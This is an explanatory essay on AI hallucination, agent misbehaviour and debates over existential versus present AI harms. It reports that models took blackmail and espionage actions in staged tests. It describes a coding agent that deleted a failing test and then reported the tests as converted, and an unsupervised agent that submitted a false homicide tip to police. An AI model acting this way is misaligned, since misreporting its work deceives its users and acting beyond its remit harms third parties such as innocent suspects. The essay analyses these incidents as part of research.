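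Researchers have produced goal-directed failures in staged tests. Anthropic calls it "agentic misalignment" when a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. In the company's earlier tests, leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. It has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. Invented scenarios can show that a model is capable of such behaviour, but they reveal little about how often it would happen in normal use.

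Some failures in ordinary programming work are harder to classify. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in around 2% of them. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a set of software tests. In its reasoning, the text it wrote before answering, the agent noted that it had removed a failing test, but its final summary listed the tests as converted, with a green tick.

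The agent had the correct information in its reasoning, so ignorance doesn't explain the false summary. But the summary may not have been deceptive. People tend to write cheerful reports on finished work, and a model could have learned that style without aiming to fool anyone. Training on tests that reward guessing makes it even harder to tell whether a false statement is deceptive, because such training can favour confident falsehoods whether or not the model has any aim of its own. The cause matters for preventing more false reports, since a search tool won't help an agent that already has the facts.

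### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 an AI agent sent a false statement to the police without anyone reading it first. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases, and filled in the form.

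The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of the killer. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields empty.

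The model's instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not forbid submitting forms, so the model practised by submitting one to a murder investigation, which a careful person would have known not to do.

The site's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay unacceptable and said that companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

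The false statement looks like ordinary hallucination. The model had to fill in a form, and "I recall seeing someone" is the sort of thing witnesses write. Nothing in the published account suggests that the model was trying to mislead the police or gain anything from the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action. The company describes most of the actions as "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction. That explanation doesn't fit the tip well, because the model had met no obstacle and was doing more or less what its instructions asked.

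No person filed the tip, which is the main difference from a fake citation. Schwartz and LoDuca could have kept *Varghese* out of their filing by looking it up. In Philadelphia, the last protection was a spam filter, which might well have missed a tip with a name and telephone number. Detectives could then have spent days on it, or questioned an innocent person who lived on the street.

The system acted in the world without supervision, as in fears about loss of control, but the incident lacks most of the other features of those fears. Haiku did not keep pursuing an aim, gather resources or resist correction, and Anthropic could turn off the internet access. The company judged that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact", which seems right for this one. The 81-day delay in reporting is more worrying than the tip itself, because the developer might be as slow to report a dangerous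 action.

### Two readings of hallucination

People can draw opposite conclusions about existential risk from the same fake cases. A sceptic may argue that a system that makes up cases is too weak to threaten humanity. Someone who expects catastrophe may answer that developers who can't stop their models from inventing things have little hope of making a more powerful system honest.

The best models now almost never invent a statute. People who found hallucinations reassuring about existential risk should therefore be less reassured than before, while those who took hallucinations as proof that AI could not be made honest should be somewhat more hopeful.

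The sceptic's argument has become much less convincing. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the task in Minsky's thought experiment, although models were still making errors that a law student could find. A system can be brilliant at one task and unreliable at another, partly because some results can be checked more strictly than others. A computer can check every step of a formal proof and discard failed attempts. If a model had a 1% chance of finding a correct proof in each independent attempt, it would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts. Lawyers have no equally strict program for deciding whether *Perconti* supports a sentence in a brief.

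Sceptics can defend the narrower claim that success on problems whose answers can be checked perfectly may not carry over to running companies or outwitting governments, where feedback is slow and a plan gets few attempts. This is a reasonable basis for doubting that people will lose control of AI, but it is much less reassuring about misuse. A model that invents steps in a dangerous recipe is little help to a terrorist, so greater accuracy would make it more useful to terrorists as well as to lawyers.

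The pessimist's argument is also too broad. A model that cites the wrong section because it doesn't know the right one has failed at recall. Developers can fix much of that with larger models and search tools, but these don't necessarily make a model more honest. Demir's experiment comes closer to testing honesty, because the models could choose "none" and often chose an unsupported holding instead. Zhang's coding sessions are better evidence still, because the agent that misreported its work had a correct account of it in its own reasoning.

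The fear that developers can't yet guarantee honesty has some support, mainly from agents whose reports contradict the information they have, and much less from fake court cases. We can't tell even from a 2% rate of misreporting in ordinary programming whether a more capable system would mislead people about something it had a strong reason to hide.

### Whether extinction talk distracts

Some researchers who study present harms object to talk of extinction. In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender urged readers of Scientific American to focus on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". Hoes and Gilardi summarise the critics as arguing that speculation about future AI draws attention away from harms that have already occurred, and that this suits technology companies. *Nature* similarly concluded in a June 2023 editorial that "fearmongering narratives about existential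 risks are not constructive", a passage quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023).

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in face analysis software, has made similar criticisms. Kasirzadeh notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who left Google to speak openly about existential risk, contrasted his concerns with Gebru's in a 2023 CNN interview, describing hers as not "existentially serious". That is true by Bostrom's definition, but someone who works on harms that people already suffer could easily hear it as a reason to ignore those harms.

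The criticism that attention to existential risk takes resources away from present harms is plausible for some resources. A legislative committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend the same month on access to court records, and a foundation can give each dollar only once. It is less clear whether attention to existential risk actually causes present harms to be neglected. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps to see which hold.

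One version of the distraction argument is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the investment, and that faster development then caused more concern about extinction. Another version is that talk of extinction makes technology executives more prominent. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and advocate self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but it questions whether talk of extinction made them prominent. It also notes that companies show concern about immediate harms to their brands.

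These objections weaken the argument without refuting it. ChatGPT could have started the boom while talk of godlike machines made it larger. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare, for instance, similar legislatures that heard different amounts of testimony about extinction.

Those who fear catastrophe mostly reply that people can worry about both current harms and existential risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why we shouldn't care about short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them. As its title suggests, a large enough danger can deserve attention even at a low probability. A later version of the paper describes a Washington Post article, published a week after *Nature*'s editorial, that called AI doom "a purely hypothetical risk". Every existential risk is hypothetical until it happens, so the label can't by itself show that a risk is too small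 to prepare for.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and argues that one concern generally supports the other. This is plausible for research into why models misreport their own work, which could help programmers now and reduce the danger from stronger systems later. The claim is weaker for a free citator or a bigger fact-checking desk, which would help tenants and newspaper readers a great deal but do almost nothing about an engineered pathogen.

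Experts with different priorities can work together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both Hinton and Kasirzadeh among its authors. Their collaboration doesn't guarantee that the governments that read the report will divide their money sensibly.

### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. In 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. They preregistered the experiments, which means they published their hypotheses and methods in advance so they couldn't choose a hypothesis after seeing the results.

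Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

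The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and by 0.25 in the June one. If they also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. The table shows the change in those ratings, with p-values adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate risks | Scale | First test | June experiment |
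|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only one of the six changes, from May, is in the direction the distraction hypothesis predicts. It just misses the usual 5% threshold after adjustment, so it would be wrong to ignore it. The larger June experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce it. The June estimate was +0.11, and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

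Participants also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. This counts against the idea that a few frightening headlines can distract people from bias and job losses.

The experiments can't settle the wider dispute. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could express more concern about one without expressing less about another, whereas a government dividing a budget has to make trade-offs. The study also measured reactions shortly after a single exposure, not the effect of years of coverage, and nobody asked participants specifically about fake court cases.

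In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes made a slightly weaker claim than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* says the study shows that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes beyond the evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

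Talk of extinction may also hold the public's attention less than its critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They write that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement, and suggest this is partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. If they are right, people who fear catastrophe have a practical reason to take present harms seriously, because those harms are what most voters care about.

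### Accumulating risk

Kasirzadeh disputes the assumption that social harms and existential risks are separate. Bostrom and Ord mostly describe a "decisive" catastrophe, a single event after which humanity can't recover. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions could gradually weaken institutions until a further shock caused a collapse. Unlike the gradual loss of influence described earlier, this process would end in a sudden breakdown.

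An illustrative scenario set in 2040 describes how this might happen. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have polluted public information so badly that rational debate is nearly impossible. Synthetic documents look the same as authentic ones, and the usual methods of verification no longer work. Surveillance has spread, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who have learned to distrust everything cannot cooperate on a recovery. Fighting between countries grows into larger wars.

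Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid global disruption from COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere. But economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent, as it must be for a risk to count as existential.

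A second objection is that so many interacting harms would be impossible to track. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and proposes monitoring for early signs of instability. Such monitoring would be useful, but Kasirzadeh leaves the thresholds for later work. Until someone specifies them, almost any social problem could count as a step towards collapse, and no observation could clearly count against the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh does accept that not every social harm has existential implications.

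Court records allow a rough test of whether false citations die out or keep spreading. Suppose each false citation leads on average to r more because lawyers, judges or models copy it. If r is below 1, one invented case produces an average of 1/(1 − r) false citations in total, which is 1.25 at r = 0.2 and 10 at r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, false citations keep accumulating until somebody intervenes.

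The known cases suggest a value far below 1. Like most documented fakes, *Varghese* hardly spread beyond the case in which it was cited. Kasirzadeh's scenario involves self-reinforcing feedback, but fabricated citations have so far had the opposite effect in law, since each exposed fake has made courts more alert.

This evidence comes almost entirely from detected fakes. Undetected ones are more likely to spread, and r could rise if research tools copied citations from rulings without the publishers' warnings. Even then, a legal system full of invented precedents would be unjust and expensive long before it endangered humanity. That danger would arise only if courts lost the ability to correct their own records and other institutions failed at about the same time.

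False news is more directly connected to the scenario because it can weaken trust. If people encountered false reports every week, some might ignore a true one telling them to evacuate, although an invented novel in a summer reading list will not by itself hinder anyone's response to a blackout. Kasirzadeh's scenario relies mostly on deliberate manipulation, so the Iranian operation that used invented columnists is a closer match than a reporter who trusted a faulty summary.

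*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues more modestly that present AI harms can magnify other existential risks instead of causing a catastrophe on their own. In a war or pandemic, for example, a government might respond more slowly if officials and the public couldn't agree on basic facts. This is plausible, but the paper is meant as a first step and leaves estimates of likelihood to future research. False citations would probably rank low among such factors, because they mostly reach the few people involved in a case.

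To prevent a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, similar to the international system against nuclear proliferation. She recommends handling accumulating harms through many specialised bodies that monitor their own sectors and share their findings. A court system could do this kind of monitoring by regularly checking a random sample of its rulings for fabricated citations, which would benefit litigants even if the harms never built up to a catastrophe.
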